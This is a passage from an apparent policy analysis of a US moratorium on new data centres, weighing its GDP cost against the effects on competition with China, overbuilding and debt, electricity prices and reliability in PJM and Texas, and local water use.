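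The United States starts well ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. China has more electricity than it needs, according to Fortune (2025), while stress on the grid limits American construction. But China is short of advanced chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites reports that chips under American export restrictions more than doubled in price on China's black market in the first half of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes newer curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

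A nationwide halt would stop the United States from adding computing capacity, and its lead over China would shrink as fast as China could make or obtain chips. The halt would not ease China's chip shortage while the export controls held. Two years without new capacity would matter a great deal if AI is advancing as quickly as the extreme scenario assumes. A pause in a single state would have little effect, because companies can build in another.

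The damage to American growth would also be smaller than the damage to American leadership. Businesses can buy AI from whoever makes it, and SemiAnalysis reports soaring use of open models such as GLM and Kimi, both Chinese. Europe benefits from American cloud services without owning the companies that provide them, but it misses out on the profits and has to trust foreign suppliers. Relying on foreign suppliers is a bigger problem for defence than for most offices.

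The federal bill's export rule could harm the United States further. It would cut off friendly countries as well as China from American hardware, which would give those friendly countries a strong reason to buy Chinese chips as they improved. Supporters could reply that the rule gives other countries a reason to pass similar laws, but this would work only if those countries valued American hardware more than being free to build without restrictions.

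### The case that companies are building too much

A halt would cost much less if many of the planned data centres would never pay for themselves. The Brookings projection of about $10 trillion by 2032 implies spending 3.5 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 2.2 per cent for the railways. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put these shares at 2.8 and 2.4 per cent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. The draft also put electrification at 1.1 per cent and the telecoms boom around 2000 at 0.8 per cent.

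The railways ruined many investors but left behind track that lasted for decades. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment, which loses its value much faster than track. Only the remaining third, about 1.1 per cent of GDP a year, goes on buildings and power supplies that might still be useful long after a crash. By that measure, the AI boom is leaving the country with less lasting infrastructure than the railways did.

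Chips have so far held their value better than many critics expected. SemiAnalysis reported that companies were renewing contracts for H100s at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier. But the median rent in Sarı's group of oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) that SpaceX has cut rents on small clusters by up to 35 per cent and that Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, though Anthropic may be moving to newer chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some start-ups rented too much. A few weeks of weaker rents after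 a year of shortage do not show that the industry has overbuilt.

Debt could turn a surplus into a wider problem. For Meta's 2 GW Hyperion campus, a joint venture with the lender Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. The bonds run until 2049, but Meta can leave at the end of each four-year lease. If it leaves and the campus sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference, so lenders depend on Meta staying solvent. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the credit-rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

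Companies are projected to spend roughly $1.2 trillion on US data centres in an average year, and supporting that spending would take a very large amount of revenue. PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* gives the example of 4.9 billion people each paying $20 a month, which would bring in about the same amount. If businesses paid that much entirely out of savings on labour, workers' share of national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points.

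Slower construction could avoid some waste. If a fifth of the projected spending went to sites nobody needed, the loss would be about 0.7 per cent of GDP a year, comparable to the cost of a halt in the substantial scenario with half the capacity replaced. A company that waited two years could also buy much better chips for the same money.

A moratorium is a poor way to avoid the waste from overbuilding, because it blocks good projects along with bad ones. Investors bear much of the loss from overbuilding, and customers gain from cheap computing. Regulators worried about a crash could limit borrowing for data centres, or require companies to disclose their lease commitments, without stopping construction.

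### Slower AI as a benefit

Some supporters of a pause accept the large growth forecasts and want to slow AI for that reason. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. A model described in ProMarket predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. On this view, a halt would give workers time to retrain and Congress time to decide how to share the gains. Many voters may agree. Schrager cites a survey in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted more obstacles to slow AI.

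People who fear that AI could kill everyone have an even stronger reason to accept lost output. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, lowering every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $4.4 trillion, or 13 per cent of a year's GDP. That is more than the halt would cost in 2030 even in the worst case above, though the output loss could continue for several years.

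Both arguments hold only if a halt would slow AI. If companies trained the same models in Canada or the Gulf, American workers would face the same competition from AI, and the United States would have less control over how safe that AI was. The federal bill's export rule is meant to prevent this, so people who want to slow AI have reason to support the provision that adds most to the bill's cost.

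## Electricity: reliability, prices and who pays

Data centres have probably changed the average American household's electricity bill by less than $80 a year so far, and economists disagree about whether they raised or lowered it. In PJM, the grid that covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, they add about $125 a year to a household's bill through one kind of charge alone. Much of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants, so households pay more, but that money is not a loss to the country.

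The dollar figures below assume a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, a little more than the national average. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) gives the average residential price in July 2026 as 18.31 cents per kWh, which makes the household's bill about $2,200 a year. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, so each extra dollar per MWh adds $12 a year to that bill.

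### How a data centre raises or lowers other people's bills

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In most American wholesale markets, the most expensive plant running sets the price that every plant receives. If a data centre makes the operator turn on a more expensive plant, the price rises for all the electricity sold at that time, including what homes were already using.

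Some grids also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, whether or not the plants run. A data centre that operates day and night adds to the peak, so the grid has to secure more capacity, which raises the price everyone pays for their share of it.

Large data centres often need new high-voltage lines and substations too. Utilities usually recover the cost of lines from all their customers, so households help pay for lines built to serve data centres.

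A data centre can also lower bills. A utility has to pay for its existing poles, wires and power stations however much electricity it sells. When a very large customer contributes to those fixed costs, everyone else has less to pay.

Suppose customers on a small grid use 10 million MWh a year, and a new data centre uses another 1 million, a constant draw of about 115 MW.

| Effect of the data centre | What changes | Existing customers, per year | One household, per year |
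|---|---|---|---|
| Higher energy price | From $40 to $42 per MWh | +$20.0m | +$24 |
| Higher capacity price | From $100 to $120 per MW per day, on 2,000 MW | +$14.6m | +$18 |
| New lines | $10m a year, shared in proportion to use | +$9.1m | +$11 |
| Existing fixed costs | $500m a year, shared over 11m MWh instead of 10m | −$45.5m | −$55 |
| Total | | −$1.8m | −$2 |

The effects nearly cancel in this example, but big customers often pay less per MWh towards the network than households do. If the data centre paid half the average rate, each household would pay about $24 a year more instead of $2 less. The three increases would be close to zero on a grid with idle plants and lines, but on a grid with no spare capacity they could be several times larger than they are here.

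### External costs and transfers

The new lines in the example cost $10 million a year in steel, land and labour, and people other than the data centre's owner pay $9.1 million of that. This $9.1 million is an external cost, as are pollution and a higher risk of blackouts.

The $20 million from the higher energy price is a transfer from households to power plant owners. Households pay more for electricity they were already using, while the plants cost no more to run. The saving on fixed costs is also a transfer, from the data centre's owner to the other customers.

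A ban that prevents a $20 million transfer does not add $20 million to national output. Weighing the whole rise in bills against the lost GDP therefore overstates what the ban achieves, because only the external costs belong in that comparison.

Transfers can still be unfair. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported on a study that found lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the rising energy costs. A government might accept some lost output to prevent a transfer from poor households to shareholders, but it could also tax the shareholders or charge the data centres.

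A price rise usually combines real costs, such as fuel and new plants, with transfers. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, as EconoTimes reported, estimates that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 per cent nationwide by 2025, and by 15 per cent in Northern Virginia. In the paper's preferred case, the national increase reaches 12.3 per cent by 2028. At a typical wholesale price of around $45 per MWh, a 6.9 per cent rise adds about $3 per MWh, or $35 a year for the household. Roughly half of the extra payments to generators would be transfers to plants whose costs are below the market price.

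### Capacity payments in PJM

PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally about three years before delivery, although the last two were closer to it. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and pays every plant it accepts the same price. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 a year later, and it is $325 for the year starting in June 2028. The auction total rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion.

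Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, estimates how much of this is due to data centres by comparing the auction results with what they would have been without data centres' existing and forecast demand. Its president told the trade publication Utility Dive that it attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion from the latest auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four.

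Data centres can account for 46 per cent of the cost but a much smaller share of demand because PJM has almost no spare capacity. In July it accepted 99 per cent of the capacity that plants offered. When supply is that tight, a few gigawatts of extra demand can raise the price sharply.

The monitor's method would assign a similar cost to any other block of demand of the same size, or to the closure of a few old plants. From 2025, PJM also changed how it counts each plant's capacity, which reduced the total. The $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

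Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts PJM's wholesale cost of power at $116.53 per MWh for January to July 2026, including $10.48 that data centres added through capacity prices. If suppliers pass on that $10.48 in proportion to use, the household pays about $126 more a year. Across the roughly 820 million MWh that PJM's customers used in the year to July, the added cost comes to $8.6 billion, or nearly $130 for each of the region's 67 million people (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). Businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay much of this directly.

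The $10.48 leaves out effects on energy prices and power lines, as Utility Dive (2026) pointed out. But data centres do not explain most of the 46 per cent rise in PJM's wholesale cost compared with the same months of 2025. Energy accounts for about $24 of the $37 increase, and total demand grew by less than 2 per cent. In the first half of the year, 45 per cent of the rise in energy prices came from penalty prices that apply when power lines exceed their limits, which happened often during a January storm. Another 35 per cent came from fuel and similar costs. Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM applied many of the penalties wrongly. Data centres did contribute to some of the strain, including in Virginia's "Data Center Alley", where lines exceeded their limits for several hours on 26 May.

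#### Who receives the money, and what a ban would save

New plants and upgrades made up only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM accepted in July, so nearly all the money will go to plants that already exist or were already planned. The high price may keep some old plants open, which is valuable, but for now most of the increase looks like a transfer from customers to plant owners. The high price is supposed to attract new plants, but they are arriving slowly, and New Jersey's utility regulators blame obstacles outside the market (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026, *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*).

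A national halt would do little to lower these payments before June 2029, because PJM has already held the main auctions for the years up to then. It might lower later payments a great deal. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built.

A single state or county can do much less to protect its residents from higher electricity bills. If Maryland blocks a data centre and the developer builds it in Virginia, PJM, which runs the grid in both states, still needs the same amount of capacity. Maryland households would then pay almost the same price for that capacity, and the state would lose the data centre's tax revenue.

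### What studies of retail prices find

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres use about 4.5 per cent of US electricity and will use 9.5 to 15 per cent by 2030, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). They would account for more than 40 per cent of the growth in electricity demand over five years. However, other Berkeley researchers found that prices tended to rise less than average in states where demand grew. The region served by the grid operator PJM was an exception, according to the consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

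Developers look for places with cheap power, so that pattern does not prove that demand lowers prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, try to correct for this by using the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways, so the plan helps to predict where companies built. The economists assume that the plan has no other link to today's electricity prices once they allow for each state's population and GDP.

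One paper reports that a doubling of data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 per cent, though its coefficient, applied exactly, gives 2.4 per cent. The effect for 2019–2024 alone is about half as large. The paper attributes the effect to fixed costs, because average prices fall as long as serving new customers costs less per kWh than the current average.

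The main weakness is that the 1947 highway plan never changes, so the estimate comes from comparing different states in the same region rather than following each state over time. States with long highways are often large, with cheap land and good sites for wind power, which could themselves lower electricity prices. When the researchers used simpler methods to follow states over time, they found almost no effect. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, and utilities gain from selling more electricity.

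Economists at MIT used utility data for 2010–2024 and found that residential electricity prices rose 2.1 per cent after data centres arrived, EconoTimes reported. The rise was 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities, and there was no rise at cooperatives. An earlier working paper from Georgia Tech also found a small rise after a county got its first data centre, according to E3.

The newest estimate, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covers 385 data centres and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that new data centres raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4 per cent of the total increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40, about 15 per cent. It found a clear increase only from colocation centres, which rent out space, and not from the big technology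 companies' own sites.

| Estimate | Where and when | Effect of data centres | Household, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | −3.5% per doubling of capacity | −$77 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | +$1.70 per MWh | +$20 |
| Dallas Fed, reported by EconoTimes | US wholesale markets, by 2025 | +6.9% | About +$35 |
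| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | US utilities, 2010–2024 | +2.1% | +$45 |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, January–July 2026 | +$10.48 per MWh, capacity only | +$126 |

The evidence is consistent with data centres having a small effect on electricity prices, up or down, while grids had spare capacity, and clearly raising prices where capacity has run short. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Retail prices also lag wholesale costs, which may be why Tuvel (2026) answered "mostly not yet" in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, even though the state is in PJM.

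#### A forecast for Texas

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the 371 data-centre projects announced or built in Texas, which would total 38.9 GW by 2030. In their main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh. Higher wholesale prices cause 68 per cent of the increase and new power lines cause the rest. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

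Paying an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour all year would cost the household $197. But the model covers only May to October, when Texans use the most power, so about $100 is a safer minimum estimate.

A pause that stopped some new data centres would reduce the price increase for households by a smaller proportion than it reduced new data-centre capacity. Wholesale prices add 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the projects and 1.12 cents with all of them. This is because once a grid needs any new power plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them.

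#### The national total

American households buy about 1.5 trillion kWh of electricity a year. If the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate applied nationwide, data centres would add about $2.6 billion a year to their bills, and under the MIT estimate about $6 billion. The Dallas Fed's figure, applied to all 4 trillion kWh that homes and businesses use, implies an extra $12 billion a year, roughly half of which would be a transfer. Even if every household faced the increase forecast for Texas, the total would be $25 billion a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of GDP.

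On the earlier estimates, a national pause on new starts would lower GDP by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent ($165 billion to $500 billion) in its second year. Higher electricity bills alone therefore cannot justify a national halt on economic grounds. This comparison slightly understates the case for a halt, because most of the lost construction output would return within a few years, while bills could stay high for as long as supply is short. But the loss of GDP is much larger than the rise in bills, and much of that rise is a transfer within the economy rather than lost output.

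New power lines also cost little compared with the data centres they serve. Zhou and colleagues estimate that serving all 38.9 GW would require $32.4 billion of new lines, or about $830 million per gigawatt. That is 2 per cent of the $41 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus. In their main case, data centres pay about $0.8 billion of the lines' $2.7 billion annual cost, and other customers pay the remaining $1.9 billion. Developers could afford to pay all of it, and special electricity rates for very large users aim to make them do so.

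### Reliability and the Texas queue

A grid that connects customers faster than it adds power plants and lines has a higher risk of blackouts. PJM's auction in July left it 6,831 MW short of the capacity it wants, with a reserve of 14.7 per cent against a target of 20 per cent. Two auctions earlier, the shortfall was about 210 MW, according to Utility Dive. PJM says it may still be able to meet demand, but with less margin for error.

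The possible damage from outages is large for the people affected but modest for the national economy. If PJM had to cut off 6.8 GW of customers for five hours, they would go without 34,000 MWh. Economists often value lost supply at $10,000 to $50,000 per MWh, so the outage would cost $340 million to $1.7 billion. A failure that lasted days in freezing weather, like the one in Texas in February 2021, would be far worse.

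Texas looks much more alarming on paper. Companies had requested 474 GW of grid connections by August 2026, more than five times the state's record peak demand, Utility Dive reported. In September 2024, requests totalled only 56 GW, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). A preliminary ERCOT forecast had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, mostly because of these requests, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

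Most of these data centres will never exist, for several reasons.

- **Money.** At $41 billion per gigawatt, the data centres in the queue would cost about $17 trillion, or half of a year's US GDP. Companies are on course to spend about $1.2 trillion a year in the whole country. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents electricity customers, used the same kind of arithmetic to show that utilities' forecasts for PJM were far too high.
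- **Power.** Texas added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Much of the recent growth is solar and batteries, which cannot run a data centre around the clock by themselves.
- **Duplicate requests.** Many requests seem to come from companies that want one data centre and are applying at several sites, as Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* explained.

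The 371 projects that Zhou and colleagues could identify add up to less than a tenth of the data-centre requests. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, lli-radar's unsigned compilation of ERCOT's slides, lists only 9 GW as approved to switch on and 3.9 GW as operating by March 2026.

Power requests for data centres that are never built can still raise other customers' bills. If planners believe these requests, utilities build lines that nobody uses, and households pay for the lines. In PJM, the requests can also raise capacity prices, and RTO Insider argues that this may already have cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Texas has no capacity market, so its households avoid that cost. But if planners dismiss too many requests for data centres that do get built, the grid will be short of power when those data centres open.

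Where data centres get built matters as much as how many there are. In the model, adding 5 GW near Houston or Austin without new equipment leaves at most 140,000 MWh of demand unmet over the season. Adding the same 5 GW at Childress, in north-west Texas, leaves 18.7 million MWh unmet. ERCOT would refuse to connect a site like that until someone had built lines or a power plant, so in practice the shortage would delay the developer before it caused blackouts for others.

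### Gas plants beside data centres

Many developers avoid the wait by building gas plants next to their data centres, which can also help households. In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing new gas plants at all the data-centre sites cuts the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh, which would save the household about $86 a year. The modelled plants are connected to the grid, so this result does not cover data centres with entirely private supplies. The saving shrinks if the plants cost more to build than expected.

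Gas turbines expose their neighbours to nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. Modern plants have equipment that removes most of these gases, but small, simple turbines without it can emit more than ten times as much per MWh. The harm therefore depends heavily on the terms of the air permit and on how many people live downwind.

Carbon dioxide is probably the largest external cost. A one-gigawatt data centre running at 90 per cent of capacity on power from an efficient gas plant would emit about 3 million tonnes a year. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate of the damage was $190 a tonne, a figure the Trump administration no longer uses. At that rate, the emissions would do about $550 million of damage a year, much of it in other countries. Over 20 years the total would be $11 billion, about two-thirds of the $16 billion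 that building the data centre adds to American output before offsets.

A ban avoids the climate damage only if the data centre is not built anywhere, since carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. But a county that rejects a gas-powered site protects its own residents from local air pollution even if the developer builds in a neighbouring state, where people may be exposed to it instead.

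## Water: national totals and local shortages

American data centres evaporate about 3 per cent as much water for cooling as the country's golf courses use, so water is almost no reason for a national halt. Water can be a good reason to refuse a particular project, because it is expensive to move and one large campus can use more than a small city. But a developer can often avoid the problem by paying for a different cooling system or a new source of water.

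### Which water a figure counts

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source such as a river, lake or aquifer. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Withdrawals far exceed consumption at power plants on the Gulf coast, which pump seawater through once and return nearly all of it. In *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, the COMPASS research programme at the University of Texas at Austin estimates that generating one kilowatt-hour for a Texas data centre takes 87 US gallons (329 litres) of withdrawals but only 0.96 gallons (3.6 litres) of consumption. Both averages look high for a grid that gets about a third of its electricity from wind and solar, which use almost no water.

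Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power plants that supply their electricity. Indirect use is usually larger, but it occurs where the power plants are, so a county that rejects a data centre saves the cooling water but may save none of the power plants' water.

### How cooling works, and why saving water costs electricity

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In evaporative cooling, water carries that heat to a tower, where fans draw air through the water and some of it evaporates, taking the heat with it. The minerals stay behind, so operators regularly drain off salty water and top up the system. In air cooling, fans blow air past hot pipes or the servers themselves. This uses almost no water, but in hot weather the fans and chillers need much more power.

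In a closed-loop system, liquid circulates through sealed pipes between the chips and a heat exchanger. The loop needs little new water once it is full, but the heat still has to leave the building. Some operators remove it with fans and others with an evaporative tower, so a "closed-loop" data centre can still consume a lot of water. To judge a site's water use, residents would need to know which method it uses.

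COMPASS gives these ranges for the main systems, per kilowatt-hour used by the computers:

| Cooling system | Water, gallons | Total electricity, kWh | Capital cost, tower = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative tower | 0.46–0.66 | 1.30–1.35 | 1 |
| Tower plus heat pump | 0.13–0.40 | 1.15–1.25 | 3 |
| Heat pump | 0.08–0.13 | 1.2–1.4 | 5 |
| Air | 0–0.01 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.5 |

At a site with 100 MW of computers running constantly, air cooling would save about 490 million gallons of water a year compared with a cooling tower, but use about 240 million kWh more electricity, taking the middle of each range. At 6 cents per kWh, the extra power would cost $14 million, or roughly $30 for every 1,000 gallons saved. American cities typically charge businesses $3 to $10 per 1,000 gallons, so most companies save money by evaporating water. At the efficient end of the range for air cooling, the extra power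 costs about $8 per 1,000 gallons saved, which makes the choice much closer.

Generating the extra electricity can also use water, which would offset part of the saving. If the electricity came from gas plants with cooling towers, which consume 0.86 gallons per kWh according to COMPASS, those plants would evaporate about 200 million gallons. With wind or solar power, the whole saving would remain.

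The trade-off is weakening for new AI sites. COMPASS describes air cooling as unsuitable for very dense computing, which is true when air is blown across the servers. But the newest AI systems can use liquid coolant at around 45°C, and outdoor fans can cool liquid that warm on most hot days without chillers or evaporation.

### Data centres, farms and golf courses

COMPASS puts direct water use by American data centres at 17 billion gallons in 2023 and cites projections that it will double or quadruple by 2028. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated indirect use for 2023 at about 211 billion gallons. That estimate is high relative to what power plants consume, probably because it includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. The other figures below come from the US Geological Survey's count for 2015 and a golf industry survey for 2020.

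| Use | Gallons a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, cooling on site | 17 billion | Consumption |
| Data centres, power supply | 211 billion | Consumption |
| Golf courses | About 550 billion | Water applied |
| Irrigation, mostly on farms | About 27 trillion | Consumption |
| All US uses | About 118 trillion | Withdrawal |

Data centres consumed less than 1 per cent as much water as irrigation, even including indirect use. If their direct use quadrupled, it would still be about an eighth of what golf courses use.

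Estimates for Texas are much less reliable. COMPASS's summary gives 5 billion gallons for direct and indirect use together in 2025, while a later chapter gives 50 billion for cooling alone. The larger figure cannot be right, because it is three times the whole country's direct use in 2023. Plausible figures are 5 billion gallons for cooling and about 50 billion once power plants are included. The larger total would be a little under 1 per cent of the state's water demand.

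COMPASS estimates that this share will reach 3 to 5 per cent between 2030 and 2040 if Texas has 40 to 60 GW of data centres, and 5 to 9 per cent if it has 70 to 110 GW. The lower range is more plausible, because the announced and completed projects that Zhou and colleagues found in Texas total 38.9 GW by 2030, and many large projects never get built. The power supply also makes a large difference. For the same number of data centres in 2040, a grid dominated by fuel-burning and nuclear plants adds more than 180 billion gallons compared with one dominated by wind and solar.

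Adding 3 to 5 per cent to water demand in Texas would make the state's projected 2030 shortage 11 to 19 per cent larger. State projections cited by the Houston research group HARC, as EnergyCapital HTX reported, put that shortage at 1.6 trillion gallons, assuming a severe drought and no new supplies. Irrigation will fall by 244 billion gallons between 2025 and 2040, but partly because the aquifer under the Panhandle is running out, and that part of the decline will not free up water for data centres near Dallas, 500 kilometres away.

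### The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles, Oregon, has about 16,000 people and a large group of Google data centres. Google used 355 million gallons of water there in 2021, nearly three times as much as five years earlier. That was more than a quarter of the city's water, but only 2 per cent of the national total for data centres and a negligible share of Oregon's water. The public learned how much Google used only in December 2022, after the city dropped a lawsuit to keep the figures from a newspaper.

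When Google wanted to expand, it agreed to pay for $28.5 million of improvements to the water system and to transfer to the city rights to 3.9 million gallons a day of groundwater, which had once belonged to an aluminium smelter that closed. Google used an average of about 1 million gallons a day in 2021, so the city gained rights to more water than the data centres were using.

Farmers and others whose wells draw on the same aquifer are most at risk. Oregon restricted pumping there decades ago because the water table was falling. Water stays in the ground when a right goes unused, so pumping under the smelter's old rights can lower the water level in neighbours' wells even though nobody has lost a legal entitlement. Some residents also worried about fish, because the city takes much of its water from mountain streams.

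A bigger campus could overwhelm the water supply of a city this size. COMPASS says a hyperscale data centre can consume up to 5 million gallons a day, while all of The Dalles, including Google, used about 3.4 million. Neighbours would have less protection in Texas, where a landowner can generally pump the groundwater beneath the property without compensating others whose wells run dry, unless a local groundwater district has set limits.

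### Water per dollar and per job

The comparison below includes cherries, the best-known crop around The Dalles, and a one-gigawatt AI campus with evaporative towers. It assumes, roughly, that an acre of cherries needs 800,000 gallons of water a year and costs $35,000 for land, trees and irrigation, and that every 13 acres provide one full-time job, counting harvest work. It assumes that the campus costs $41 billion, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, and has 200 staff.

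| | Google in The Dalles | 1 GW AI campus | 400 acres of cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a year, gallons | 355m | About 3.4bn | About 325m |
| Investment | About $1.8bn | $41bn | $14m |
| Gallons a year per $1,000 invested | 200 | 80 | 23,000 |
| Lasting jobs | About 200 | 200 | About 30 |
| Gallons a year per job | 1.8m | 17m | 11m |

Per dollar invested, the orchard uses more than 100 times as much water as Google. Per job, Google still uses less water than the orchard, but the AI campus uses more, because it uses almost ten times as much water as Google with the same number of staff.

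Water use per dollar invested is a poor guide to who should get the water. Most of the money spent on a data centre buys chips made elsewhere, so little of it reaches the county, while an orchard's revenue pays local pickers and packers. The ratio also ignores that cooling towers evaporate the most water in hot weather, when rivers are low and crops need irrigation.

More importantly, the ratio does not measure what each user would lose with less water. A data centre that lost its supply could switch to air cooling, which in the example above would cost about $30 per 1,000 gallons of water saved. The water is therefore worth roughly $30 per 1,000 gallons to it at most, however much the chips cost. Cherries bring in perhaps $12 per 1,000 gallons, and a grower who gets no water in a dry summer can lose the trees as well as the crop. The data centre can probably still outbid the orchard, but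 by a factor of two or three instead of 100.

### What Texas has found out

Texas's long-term water plan contains almost nothing about data centres. The Texas Water Development Board approved a draft in July, and the final version, due in 2027, probably won't detail their water use (Webb, 2026, *Texas green-lights water plan lacking data center forecasts*). Legislators heard the same at a House hearing in August (Corning, 2026, *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water*). Most of the plan's data dates from 2020, and the 2032 edition will probably rely on figures from 2026 and 2027, before many of the new sites open, according to E&E News' *Texas water plan ignores data center surge*.

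To fill the gap, the board and the Public Utility Commission surveyed operators in April 2026, asking how much water they consume, where it comes from, how they cool their servers and whether they generate their own power. State law requires the commission to share the answers with the board and report to the governor. Fewer than a third of the companies had replied by late June, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026), and in August Inside Climate News reported that only 28 had done so. *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* (Martin, 2026) found that the state has no complete list of operators, so some may never have received the survey.

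Governor Abbott's audit got a far better response. It asked for each project's peak water consumption, water sources and cooling system (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*). Nearly all the large users answered, probably because a company that ignored the audit risked losing its grid connection.

The water board does not appear to have published any findings by early December, and only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their details (Foxhall (2026), in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). A county deciding on a project in 2026 therefore has to get the figures from the developer.

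### When water could justify a refusal

Water alone is enough reason to refuse a project if the local supply cannot meet existing demand in a dry year, the project would draw on that supply, and the developer will not use dry cooling or bring in new water. A city can decide this by comparing the site's peak summer use with what its wells and reservoirs can deliver in a drought, because a shortage may not show up in annual averages.

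Corpus Christi, on the Texas coast, could meet that test. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships reports that the city is approaching a water emergency that could mean sharp cuts for households, businesses and industry. Drought and demand from petrochemical plants are the main causes, so a ban on data centres would not end the shortage. A new refinery would worsen the shortage as much as a data centre that used the same amount of water, which is an argument for limiting every large new water user.

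In most other places a developer could afford to solve the problem. Desalinated seawater costs very roughly $10 per 1,000 gallons. At that price, all the cooling water for the one-gigawatt campus would cost $34 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of even the lower estimate of its rental income. West Texas also has a large source of water that isn't used for drinking. Oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin bring up 20 million barrels of salty water a day, and COMPASS says a fifth of it has a low enough salt content for ordinary desalination membranes. That fifth is 168 million gallons a day, though plants would recover only part of it as fresh water and would have to dispose of the brine.

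A statewide pause is harder to defend on these grounds. COMPASS finds that several planned AI sites in West and Central Texas are in areas heading for water shortages, while East Texas has water to spare, so a statewide pause would block projects in both. The best argument for a pause is the lack of information. Cities, groundwater districts, river authorities and private suppliers each control part of the state's water, which is why researchers at the University of Texas at Austin (2026) recommend planning water, power and permits together. A pause of a few months might be reasonable if officials could not tell which supplies were at risk. But Texas could get this information by refusing grid connections to companies that do not provide it, without delaying those that do.

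Nationally, the cost of the water is tiny compared with the cost of pausing new data centres. Using desalinated seawater to replace every gallon that data centres consumed in 2023, including at the power plants that supply them, would cost about $2.3 billion a year, not counting the cost of moving it inland. A national pause on new starts would lower GDP by an estimated $165 billion to $500 billion in its second year. It would also save water in places that have plenty, such as Ohio, which would not help refill wells in Oregon.

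## A pause compared with charges and conditions

Making builders pay for the harm their data centres do is usually better than stopping them, because most of the harm costs far less to prevent than the data centres are worth. A limit on building works better where one more project could cause blackouts or empty a reservoir, but even there the right limit usually allows some building. A pause makes most sense when there are no rules yet to make builders pay. That argument for a pause became weaker on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed a law that makes data centres pay for the grid equipment they need.

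### When a limit works better than a charge

A charge equal to the harm a data centre does to other people lets companies decide whether to build. They will build only if the project is worth more than the charge. Officials have to estimate the harm, but not the value of each project.

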